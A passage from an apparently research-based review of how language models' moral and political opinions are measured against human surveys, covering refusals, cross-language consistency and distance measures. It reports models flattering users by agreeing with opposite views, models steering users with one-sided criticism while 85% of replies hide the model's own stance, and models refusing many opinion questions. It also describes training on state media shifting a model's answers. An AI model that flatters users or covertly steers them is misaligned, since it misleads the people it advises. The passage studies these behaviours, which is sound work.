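| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigned to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

The models were consistent here because they mostly missed the change, so their consistency isn't the good sign it would normally be in a measurement. They missed it even though the instructions had warned that some scenarios would seem bizarre and that this was not an error. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize from similar wording more than from similar meaning, so close agreement on familiar scenarios is poor evidence about new ones. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably notice that shaving someone is harmless. But the test is still worth running, because researchers who use only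 well-known scenarios can't tell moral judgment from memory.

The language of a question can also affect a model's answer. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3. They asked each question 300 times in English, in simplified Chinese (as used in mainland China) and in traditional Chinese (as used in Taiwan). On most questions, a model's distribution of answers was nearly the same across languages, but on a minority it differed substantially.

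Across all 260 items together, a model's answers in English tended to be closer to the English answers of other companies' models than to its own answers in Chinese. The differences on most questions could still be small, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many items. Some of the gap may also come from the translations. Han and Liu used the survey's own versions, which real respondents had heard, but even careful translations can differ slightly in meaning.

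Some newer models answer much more consistently across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. The analysis covers only eight models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions that came with only a short summary. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 98% of the referendums and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, while Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%.

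A prompt can also reveal what the user thinks. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published test prompts in which an invented user describes themselves, states a view on a question from philosophy, and asks for the model's view. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) adapted these prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama 2 and Mistral models, swapping the order of "yes" and "no" to control for position. In one example, both GPT models and the largest Llama 2 agreed with each of two users who held opposite views about a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience). The Mistral models agreed with the user on about 72% of the philosophy prompts.

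Researchers still use this test, but its scores can overstate how much a model defers to the user. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) drew 300 prompts from the PhilPapers part of the set and counted every match with the user's view as deference. The user's view was labeled A in 120 of them, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to defer 40% of the time. A model may also match the user's view because it would have given that answer anyway. A better design asks each question three times, once with no stated view, once with a user who favors one side, and once with a user who favors the other.

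### Refusals and "other" answers as missing data

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether capital punishment is permissible, and gets 34 answers of "permissible", 14 of "impermissible" and 52 refusals. The share of "permissible" answers depends heavily on what happens to the refusals:

| Treatment of the 52 refusals | Share "permissible" |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 71% |
| Count each as half "permissible", half "impermissible" | 60% |
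| Count them all as "impermissible" | 34% |
| Count them all as "permissible" | 86% |

In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans who took a side called the death penalty justified. Dropping the model's refusals gives it the same percentage. Among philosophers who took a side, about 19% chose "permissible". Counting every refusal as "impermissible" would put the model at 34%, closer to the philosophers than to the public. The 48 usable answers don't show which comparison is right.

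Something similar happened in Barmettler's study, where Mistral Large voted "yes" on 17% of the referendums in German and on 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. Counting the refusals as "no" lowers the Romansh figure to about 48% and the gap between the languages from 65 points to 31.

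Refusals are often not random, so dropping them can bias a comparison. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey and left out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. The excluded questions included the two that people most often declined to answer, which asked for their position on the left–right scale (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). The remaining questions were probably less sensitive than the original set.

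Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that if researchers filter out refusals before scoring, a model can refuse some groups more often than others without affecting its score.

A model's refusal rate depends on whether one counts conversations or topics. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used simulated users with three personas to question models on 38 topics. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the conversations in which the user asked directly for its view, but it refused all three personas on only 7.9% of the topics. When the users argued for a position, every model's refusal rate fell to 1% or less.

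If a forced choice prevents the model from answering "other", researchers should leave out people's "other" answers too, as with the trolley problem. If they want to keep those answers, they have to give the model the same option.

### What a stable answer shows about advice

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure (Ye, Jin and colleagues, *Large language model psychometrics*, 2025). A model's forced choice is reliable if the model picks the same answer in every option order, language and paraphrase, but the model may still behave differently when someone asks it for help with a decision.

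Barmettler found some evidence that models' political positions differ between a questionnaire and referendum votes. On a questionnaire of policy proposals, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the referendums, most of them agreed more with center and center-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes (correlation −0.25), although with eight models the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

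Pradhan and colleagues tested models' advice directly, using 220 contested questions on subjects from moral dilemmas and public policy to etiquette and software. They first asked each of six models every question six times, forcing a choice between two answers and presenting them in both orders. Only 13 of the 1,320 model-question pairs split evenly, so the models nearly always favored one answer. Then, in new conversations, a user who had been asked the same question leaned toward one answer and wanted help thinking it through.

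The scoring separates two influences. Suppose a reply scores +3 in favor of the model's side when the user leans that way, and −1 when the user leans the other way. The average of the two scores, 1, is the pull of the model's own side. Half the difference between them, 2, is the pull of the user's view. On the public policy questions, four of the models came out as follows:

| Model | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Pull of its own side | Pull of the user's view | Replies with no verdict |
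|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |

The other two, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B, resembled Ministral. Grok and Muse both made firm forced choices, so they would look similarly opinionated in a survey, but they behaved very differently in conversation. All six of Grok's replies about canceling student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned, while Muse rarely reached a verdict on policy questions. Sonnet's forced choices were much weaker than Muse's, but their conversational replies were about equally noncommittal, so a researcher who read only those replies would have missed the difference.

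The models favored the side they had picked in forced choices more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy questions. Across all subjects, replies criticized the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of cases when that view conflicted with the model's forced choice, and in 16% when the two agreed. Of the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model held a view. The side a model picks on a survey is therefore a fair guide to which way its moral advice will lean but a poor guide to how strongly, and users will seldom learn from the model which side it picked.

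These results also partly address the worry that forcing a model to choose creates an opinion it didn't have. For the three models whose internal activity they could inspect, Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from that activity whether the user's view matched the model's forced choice. Ministral's policy advice mostly followed the user's view, but the classifier was still right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers pushed the activity in the opposite direction, two of the three models switched sides in their replies. The forced choice evidently corresponds to something in these models that can shape their advice, even when the advice barely reflects it. However, the study used only one English template for each kind of request, so the size of these effects may depend on wording, as survey answers do.

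## Measuring how far a model is from a group

Suppose that 31% of the public and 75% of philosophers oppose some practice, that everyone else accepts it, and that a model opposes it on every run. These numbers are invented but resemble the real ones for capital punishment. The model is clearly closer to the philosophers, but how much closer depends on the measure. Most measures also put the model some distance from the philosophers, even though it always gives the answer most of them give.

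There is no standard measure of how far a model's answers are from human answers. Of the 25 studies listed in Libovický's review of this work, 16 have a stated measure, and those 16 use eight different ones.

### Agreement and overlap

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the model gives the group's most common answer. On the invented question, the model agrees with philosophers and disagrees with the public. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared models' verdicts with the majority verdicts of human annotators on 500 moral test items. Agreement was often high, but even where the verdicts matched, the models' reasons differed from the annotators', for instance in the weight they gave to harm, respect or promise-keeping.

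Agreement ignores the size of the majority. A group that splits 51–49 counts the same as one that splits 99–1.

The overlap score uses the whole answer distribution. For each answer, take the smaller of the group's share and the model's share, then add these up:

overlap = 100 × Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the percentage of the group that gives answer i, and qᵢ is the percentage of the model's runs that give that answer. The model's overlap with the public is min(31, 100) + min(69, 0) = 31. Its overlap with philosophers is min(75, 100) + min(25, 0) = 75.

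Researchers more often report what is left over, called the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, or 0.69 for the public and 0.25 for philosophers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a comparison of base models and assistants as simulators of public opinion, averages this distance over its questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains it as the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. To match the philosophers, 25 of the model's 100 runs would have to switch to accepting the practice.

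### Earth mover's distance for ordered answers

Many survey questions have answers ordered from one extreme to the other, but the overlap score ignores that order. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question to which everyone answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and one that always answers "Not at all" both have an overlap of zero, although the first is closer.

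The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, fixes this by counting how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. Suppose the invented survey had offered four answers:

| Answer | Public | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 11% | 45% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 30% |
| Somewhat accept | 40% | 15% |
| Strongly accept | 29% | 10% |

For a scale with K answers, the formula compares running totals:

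distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

F(k) is the share of the group that chose answer k or an earlier one, and G(k) is the same share for the model's answers. The philosophers' running totals are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90. If the model always answers "strongly oppose", its totals are 1, 1 and 1, so its distance from philosophers is 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.90 steps. Its distance from the public is 0.89 + 0.69 + 0.29 = 1.87 steps.

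Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its maximum (three steps here) and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 means a perfect match. On this scale, the model scores 0.70 with philosophers and 0.38 with the public.

A milder model that always answers "somewhat oppose" is 0.80 steps from philosophers, so it counts as closer to them than the first model, even though more philosophers strongly oppose the practice than somewhat oppose it. The overlap score reverses this ranking, with 45 for the first model and 30 for the milder one. A model that always gives the same answer gets its highest overlap score by choosing the group's most common answer, but its lowest earth mover's distance by choosing the group's median answer.

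The calculation also treats all steps as the same size. Moving from "somewhat oppose" to "somewhat accept" counts as much as moving from "strongly oppose" to "somewhat oppose", although only the first goes from opposing to accepting. When an answer such as "Neither" comes last on the list, Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average of the other answers' positions. They leave refusals out of this calculation and compare them separately.

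*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distance to the World Values Survey's ten-point scale and also accounts for the size of the human sample. Some comparisons involve narrow groups, and results from 15 respondents are much less certain than results from 350. With 15 people, a share of 31% has a margin of error of about 23 points. The study therefore redraws each group's answers at random 1,000 times, recalculates the distance each time, and reports the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

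### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how poorly one distribution predicts another. It is infinite if people give an answer that the model never gives, as in the invented example. It also changes if the two distributions are swapped, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that this could reverse a conclusion about how well a model represents people.

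The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common, and terms with a share of zero count as zero. The philosophers are 75% opposed and 25% not, and the model is 100% opposed, so their average is 87.5% opposed and 12.5% not. The philosophers' sum is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.875) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125), or 0.083. The model's is log₂(1/0.875), or 0.193. Half the total is 0.138, which is the divergence between the model and the philosophers. The same steps give 0.483 for the model and the public.

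Some studies report the square root of this figure, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses it for unordered answers and the earth mover's distance for ordered ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two distances with equal weight. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, mainly uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a related measure, and adds the earth mover's distance to account for the order of the answers.

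These measures all place the invented model nearer to philosophers, but they disagree about how much nearer:

| Measure | Distance from public | Distance from philosophers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.69 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Earth mover's, four answers | 1.87 | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.48 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.9 |

A claim that a model is "twice as far" from one group as from another therefore means little without the name of the measure.

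With real data, the choice of measure can even change which setup is closer to a group. Libovický asked a Llama 3 model to answer with only a number and compared its answers with those of Americans. Random sampling gave a smaller average squared difference than greedy decoding (0.073 against 0.098) but a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.99 against 1.71). Across all the setups, the two measures correlated at only 0.47.

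### Why a divided group always looks distant

The invented model opposes the practice more uniformly than either group does, which lowers its score with both. If a respondent always gives the same answer, its share for every other answer is zero, so its overlap with a group is the share of the group that gives that answer. The highest score it can get is therefore the share of the group that gives the most common answer, which is 75 for the philosophers, 69 for the public, and 55 for a group that splits 55–45.

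The ceiling applies to people too. A philosopher picked at random from the invented group has a 75% chance of being in the majority, with an overlap of 75, and a 25% chance of being in the minority, with an overlap of 25. The average is 62.5. By this measure the model, at 75, is closer to philosophers than the average philosopher is. (In general, the average member's score is the sum of the squared shares. For the public it is about 57.)

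*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* points out that a distance can only be called large relative to a baseline, and the average member's score is one possible baseline. Santurkar and colleagues use a more demanding one: how close each of 60 demographic groups comes to the whole US population. It is more demanding because a group's members disagree with each other, so the group can match the population's split of opinion, which a respondent who gives only one answer cannot do.

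A model can get a good overlap score without having a steady view. If a coin flip decides its answer on each run, it opposes the practice half the time. Its overlap is then 31 + 50 = 81 with the public and 50 + 25 = 75 with philosophers. A model that always opposes the practice gets the same score with philosophers but a much lower one with the public. On any question with two answers, flipping a coin scores higher than always siding with the majority if the majority is below 75%.

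The ceiling also complicates a finding in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). The study took 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum and compared the share of commenters who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's runs that did. (With two answers, this difference is the total variation distance.) The GPT models, which did best individually, had an average gap of 0.25, rising to about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided people most. Russo and colleagues conclude that models match human judgment only where people largely agree.

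Arithmetic could explain much of that pattern. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. The rising gap therefore shows that models fail to reproduce people's disagreement, which the study set out to test, but not that they judge the hard cases badly. Russo and colleagues also found that models often settled on one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

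### Ways around the ceiling

One remedy is to pool many models and treat each as a single respondent. If eight out of ten models oppose the invented practice and two accept it, the pool's overlap is 51 with the public and 95 with philosophers. In Russo and colleagues' study, pooling the models reduced the average gap slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22.

Pooling helped more in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), where people and models labeled political texts. The total variation distance from the human labels was 0.57 to 0.59 for single models and 0.49 for the pool. The pool's distance was not far above the 0.45 between one set of people and another.

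But a pool's answers depend on which models the researcher includes. Including five versions of one company's model counts that company five times. If all the models oppose the practice, pooling them does not raise the ceiling. Users also learn little from a pool about the one model they are talking to.

Another remedy is to read the model's answer probabilities. A model that gives "oppose" a probability of 80% may choose it every time under greedy decoding, but its probabilities give the same overlaps as the pool, 51 and 95. Santurkar and colleagues measured models this way. The method didn't help much with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% on one answer. The probabilities can also reflect a bias toward whichever answer is labeled A.

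Santurkar and colleagues also tried the reverse, sharpening the human distribution until nearly all of it fell on one answer. They applied the temperature formula used in sampling from a model to people's answers. A temperature of 0.25 raises odds to the fourth power, so the philosophers' odds of 3 to 1 become 81 to 1, and about 99% of them count as opposed. The public's opposition shrinks from 31% to about 4%. The model's overlaps with the two groups are then 99 and 4, which makes it very clear which group the model is closer to but treats each group as if it had almost no dissenters.

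Researchers can also ignore distance and record only which side a model takes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) classifies a respondent as preferring the action that breaks a moral rule if the share choosing it is above 60%, as preferring to follow the rule if the share is below 40%, and as ambiguous otherwise. With the same cutoffs, the invented public accepts the practice, while the philosophers and the model oppose it.

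This avoids penalizing a model for giving the same answer every time, but it treats 61% and 100% alike. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* therefore also reports other measures. On these, Claude 4.5 and GPT models, which did well on the three-way comparison, were much more certain than people, including in cases where they disagreed with the human consensus. The older Claude 3 Haiku was closer to people in how uncertain it was.

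The best remedy depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace survey respondents with a model needs it to reproduce the group's disagreements, so a low overlap is a real failure. For someone who wants to know whether a model sides with the public or with philosophers, the side it takes is a better measure than the overlap score, which also depends on how well the model reproduces disagreement within each group. This measure requires enough questions on which the two groups take opposite sides.

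### What averages and correlations hide

Most studies average their results over many questions, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model opposes one practice 25 percentage points more often than the public does and another 25 points less often, its average difference from the public on the two is zero.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracted people's average ratings of moral violations from models' ratings. On average, the models were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and milder about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study reports each category separately. A single average across the categories would have hidden part of both differences, because the positive and negative values would have partly cancelled out.

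Taking absolute differences before averaging keeps positive and negative differences from canceling, but it also hides whether the model is stricter or more lenient than the public. The model in the example would have an average difference of 25 points, the same as a model that was 25 points stricter than the public about everything. Readers need both the signed and the absolute averages to tell the two models apart.

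Averages can mislead within a single question as well. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, the country's mean is 5.5. A model that answers 5 and 6 equally often has the same mean, although nobody in that country gave either answer.

Correlation measures whether a model and a group rank questions in the same order and space them similarly. With xⱼ for the group's answer to question j, yⱼ for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the usual formula is:

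r = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² × Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²)

Subtracting the averages removes any constant shift, and dividing by the spread removes any stretching of the scale. Take four invented practices and a model that opposes each one 25 points more often than the public does:

| Practice | Public opposed | Model opposed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 56% |
| B | 40% | 65% |
| C | 45% | 70% |
| D | 48% | 73% |

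The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model is on the opposite side from the public's majority every time.

Schröder and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 across 464 scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. With such a wide range, a model can get a high correlation largely by telling mild wrongs from severe ones, and it may still do badly on the cases that people argue about.

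Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, compared with 57 among the human averages, so they gave identical ratings to situations that people judged very differently.

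## Model answers against public opinion

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers with those of the American public on 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are all now obsolete. The comparison, called OpinionQA, is still useful because it split the public into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and politics, so it could show which Americans a model most resembled.

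None of the models was close to overall public opinion. All 60 groups were closer to it than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

### What changed between base models and assistants

The base models answered most like moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models answered most like liberals, the well educated, people with high incomes and people who aren't religious. The scores below are for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a post-trained one, text-davinci-003. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

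| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model matched every group here less closely than the base model did, and its score dropped least for liberals. One would expect this from a model that put nearly all its probability on a single answer.

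The liberal tilt was real, though. When Santurkar and colleagues gave more weight to each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003 was close to liberals and moderates on contentious topics. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates his support even among Democrats.

The gaps between political groups were larger than those between income groups. For text-davinci-003, the gap between liberals and the very conservative was 0.060, compared with 0.016 between the top and bottom income groups.

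The pattern also varied by topic. On some topics, such as religion, even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. The group it matched best overall was also its best match on only 57.5% of topics, averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training doesn't necessarily pull a model toward liberals.

All nine models poorly matched the views of some groups, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who frequently attended religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match slightly. But on 500 contentious questions, the improvement tended to be similar for every group, so the groups that had matched poorly still matched worse than the others.

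OpinionQA covers only the United States, and Santurkar and colleagues called for versions that cover other societies. One of those colleagues, Esin Durmus, led such a project the same year. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to opinion around the world with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA.

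### Where current models fall

In June 2026, The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and placed the models on the survey's cultural map. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes the results and quotes the magazine at length. Most models landed in the corner for secular and self-expression values, along with most Western democracies, and were generally further into it than those countries. The exception was xAI's Grok, which scored high on self-expression but, on the post's reading of the chart, was more traditional than nearly every country.

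The models also differed widely from each other, and a model's maker was a poor predictor of its position. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's commentary on the same test, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were next to each other, furthest toward self-expression. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were nearly identical. But DeepSeek R1 and a later model from the same company, DeepSeek V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional-to-secular axis.

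A model could lie outside the range of countries on the map and still be close to millions of people. Each country's point is the average of a thousand or more people who disagree with each other, so countries lie much closer together than individuals do. Many Swedes, for example, are more secular than the average Swede. A model's answers are more like one person's than a nation's. To check whether a model is close to many people, researchers could plot individual respondents on the map, or groups such as graduates with no religion.

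The map is also weak evidence about moral questions, since few of its measures are moral judgments. In its other, more direct test, The Economist asked the models questions from a regular survey of American voters and scored their answers on economic and social issues. According to Why Evolution Is True, all the models were much closer to 2020 Biden voters than to Trump voters. All except DeepSeek V3.2, the only socially conservative model in the test, favored affirmative action for women and minorities.

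Grok models were closer to the center than the others on economic questions but just as liberal on social ones. Their liberal social answers, such as support for same-sex marriage, are compatible with Grok's traditional position on the map, since someone can hold those views and still value religion, national pride and authority.

The models disagreed on individual questions more than the word "liberal" suggests. Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright. ChatGPT generally agreed that schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok was opposed, and Claude set out both sides without choosing.

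### Left of whom?

Other tests in 2026 gave similar results, at least by American standards. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a political test that researchers gave to 16 leading models dozens of times. Fifteen of them consistently scored on the left. Although a survey's setup can easily change its result, reordering or rewording the questions made almost no difference.

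But "left" depends on where a country's parties stand. Supporting tax-funded health care for everyone is left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. Karlgren (2026) reports in *Forskare* that researchers at Chalmers, a Swedish university, tested six large models and found five in the political center. Most models also came out nearer to the center on Barmettler's Swiss referendums than on a questionnaire.

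Forced choices about elections can separate models much more sharply. In October 2026, a research group called Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked three times per race, with web search turned on and an instruction not to hedge. The results, as reported in Taiwan by 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, were nearly opposite:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
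| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a major-party candidate | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, chose the Democrat | 97.4% | 8.3% |
| Of these, chose the Republican | 2.6% | 91.7% |

Grok's result is hard to reconcile with its socially liberal answers in The Economist's test, though the versions may have differed, and whom to vote for is a different question from what is right. The result also depended heavily on the setup. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the original question. The 92% figure therefore applies to only one way of using Grok, and most of its users would never see such an answer.

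### Chinese models and American answers

Some models from different countries sit very close together on The Economist's map, which suggests that they can have similar values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten American and ten Chinese models. They used the 19 World Values Survey items on what is justifiable and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered every item 20 times.

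To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues standardized each set of ratings so that its average was zero, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets. For ratings centered this way, cosine similarity equals correlation, so it doesn't show whether the model or the person is stricter overall.

All the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in the respondents' own language raised similarity by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it shared their nationality. This main comparison excludes five models that refused some items every time. Abortion was one of those items, so the excluded models may be the more cautious ones.

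To find out which items caused the gap, the researchers removed them one at a time. Homosexuality had the largest effect, accounting for about a tenth of the gap. The models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and claiming benefits without entitlement as less justifiable. Abortion and divorce also contributed a little. The models' and Americans' views were broadly liberal by comparison, though objecting to benefit fraud isn't especially liberal.

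On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, statements about care accounted for about a third of the gap. Americans and the models rated these statements highest of all, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Removing the statements about loyalty and authority made the models more similar to people from both countries, so the models differed somewhat from both publics on these two values.

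Some of the apparent American tilt on this questionnaire isn't specific to models. The average Chinese ratings were also slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. The tilt was much larger for all 20 models, so this accounts for only part of it, but it shows why a human baseline is necessary. Because the comparison includes only two countries, it can't show whether the models are even closer to people elsewhere, such as Danes or Canadians.

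### Knowing what people think

Some studies report much closer matches with the World Values Survey, with correlations of up to 0.90, but they instead ask models what people in a given country accept. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) prompted models to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether the behavior is acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to 1. It compared 20 models' scores with average opinion in 55 countries on the 19 World Values Survey items, and in 39 countries on Pew's eight moral questions.

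Claude 3 Opus's answers correlated most closely with public opinion, at 0.90 on the World Values Survey and 0.89 on the Pew survey. GPT-4o was close behind, while o1-mini had the lowest correlation on the World Values Survey, at 0.67. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, and was especially low in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

These figures measure how accurately models describe public opinion, so they don't conflict with the finding that models answer like liberal Westerners. A model can correctly report that most people in a country condemn homosexuality and still rate it as justifiable when asked for its own answer.

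A correlation of 0.90 can overstate even a model's knowledge of public opinion, because it pools all countries and topics, from terrorism to divorce. A model could score well without knowing much about how views differ between countries such as Nigeria and Norway.

An earlier set of small models understated how much moral views differ between countries. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores on each topic varied from country to country. On the World Values Survey items, the average variance was 0.075 for people and between 0.004 and 0.021 for the models. The models also rated the acts far too favorably, with every model's average above zero, while the human average was −0.58. These models had fewer than a billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

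The correlations also seem to depend a lot on the setup. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used the same two surveys as *EvalMORAAL* but found a World Values Survey correlation of only 0.50 for GPT-4o, against 0.89 in *EvalMORAAL*. The step-by-step prompt in *EvalMORAAL* may explain that difference, but it can't explain the one for Llama 3.3 70B, because both studies scored that model by comparing the probabilities of statements such as "In Kenya, divorce is right" and "In Kenya, divorce is wrong". One study reports a correlation of 0.04 and the other 0.66. If modest changes in the adjectives and scoring can change the correlation that much, neither number is a reliable estimate of what the model has learned about public opinion.

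The two studies also disagree about which topics are hard. The table gives average errors on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Study | Smallest errors | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| *EvalMORAAL*, best models | Drinking alcohol (0.17), cheating on taxes (0.18), gambling (0.20) | Political violence (0.41), wife-beating (0.37), terrorism (0.37) |
| *Exploring Cultural Variations*, all models | Death penalty (0.36), euthanasia (0.38), claiming benefits without entitlement (0.39) | Political violence (0.95), suicide (0.92), stealing property (0.84) |

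The scoring probably explains much of why models appear worst at judging violence and theft. *Exploring Cultural Variations* stretched each model's scores to fill the whole scale. A weak model, whose scores are mostly noise, will then tend to score most acts near the middle. Middling scores are far from public opinion on stealing, which people almost everywhere condemn, but quite close to average opinion on the death penalty, which divides people. A model can therefore appear to judge the death penalty well even if it knows nothing about it.

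In *EvalMORAAL*, the errors on violence mostly come from models being too harsh. The 20 models gave wife-beating an average score of −0.87, and no country can score below −1, so excessive leniency can account for at most 0.13 of the average error, which was 0.37 even for the best models. The rest of the error comes from models condemning wife-beating more strongly than the survey respondents apparently did. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because the study counted missing answers as a neutral zero, which makes the public look milder than it is.

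### Training text as a cause

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, provide experimental evidence that training text can change the opinions a model expresses. They further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, its answers were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect also appeared in other languages and was strongest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

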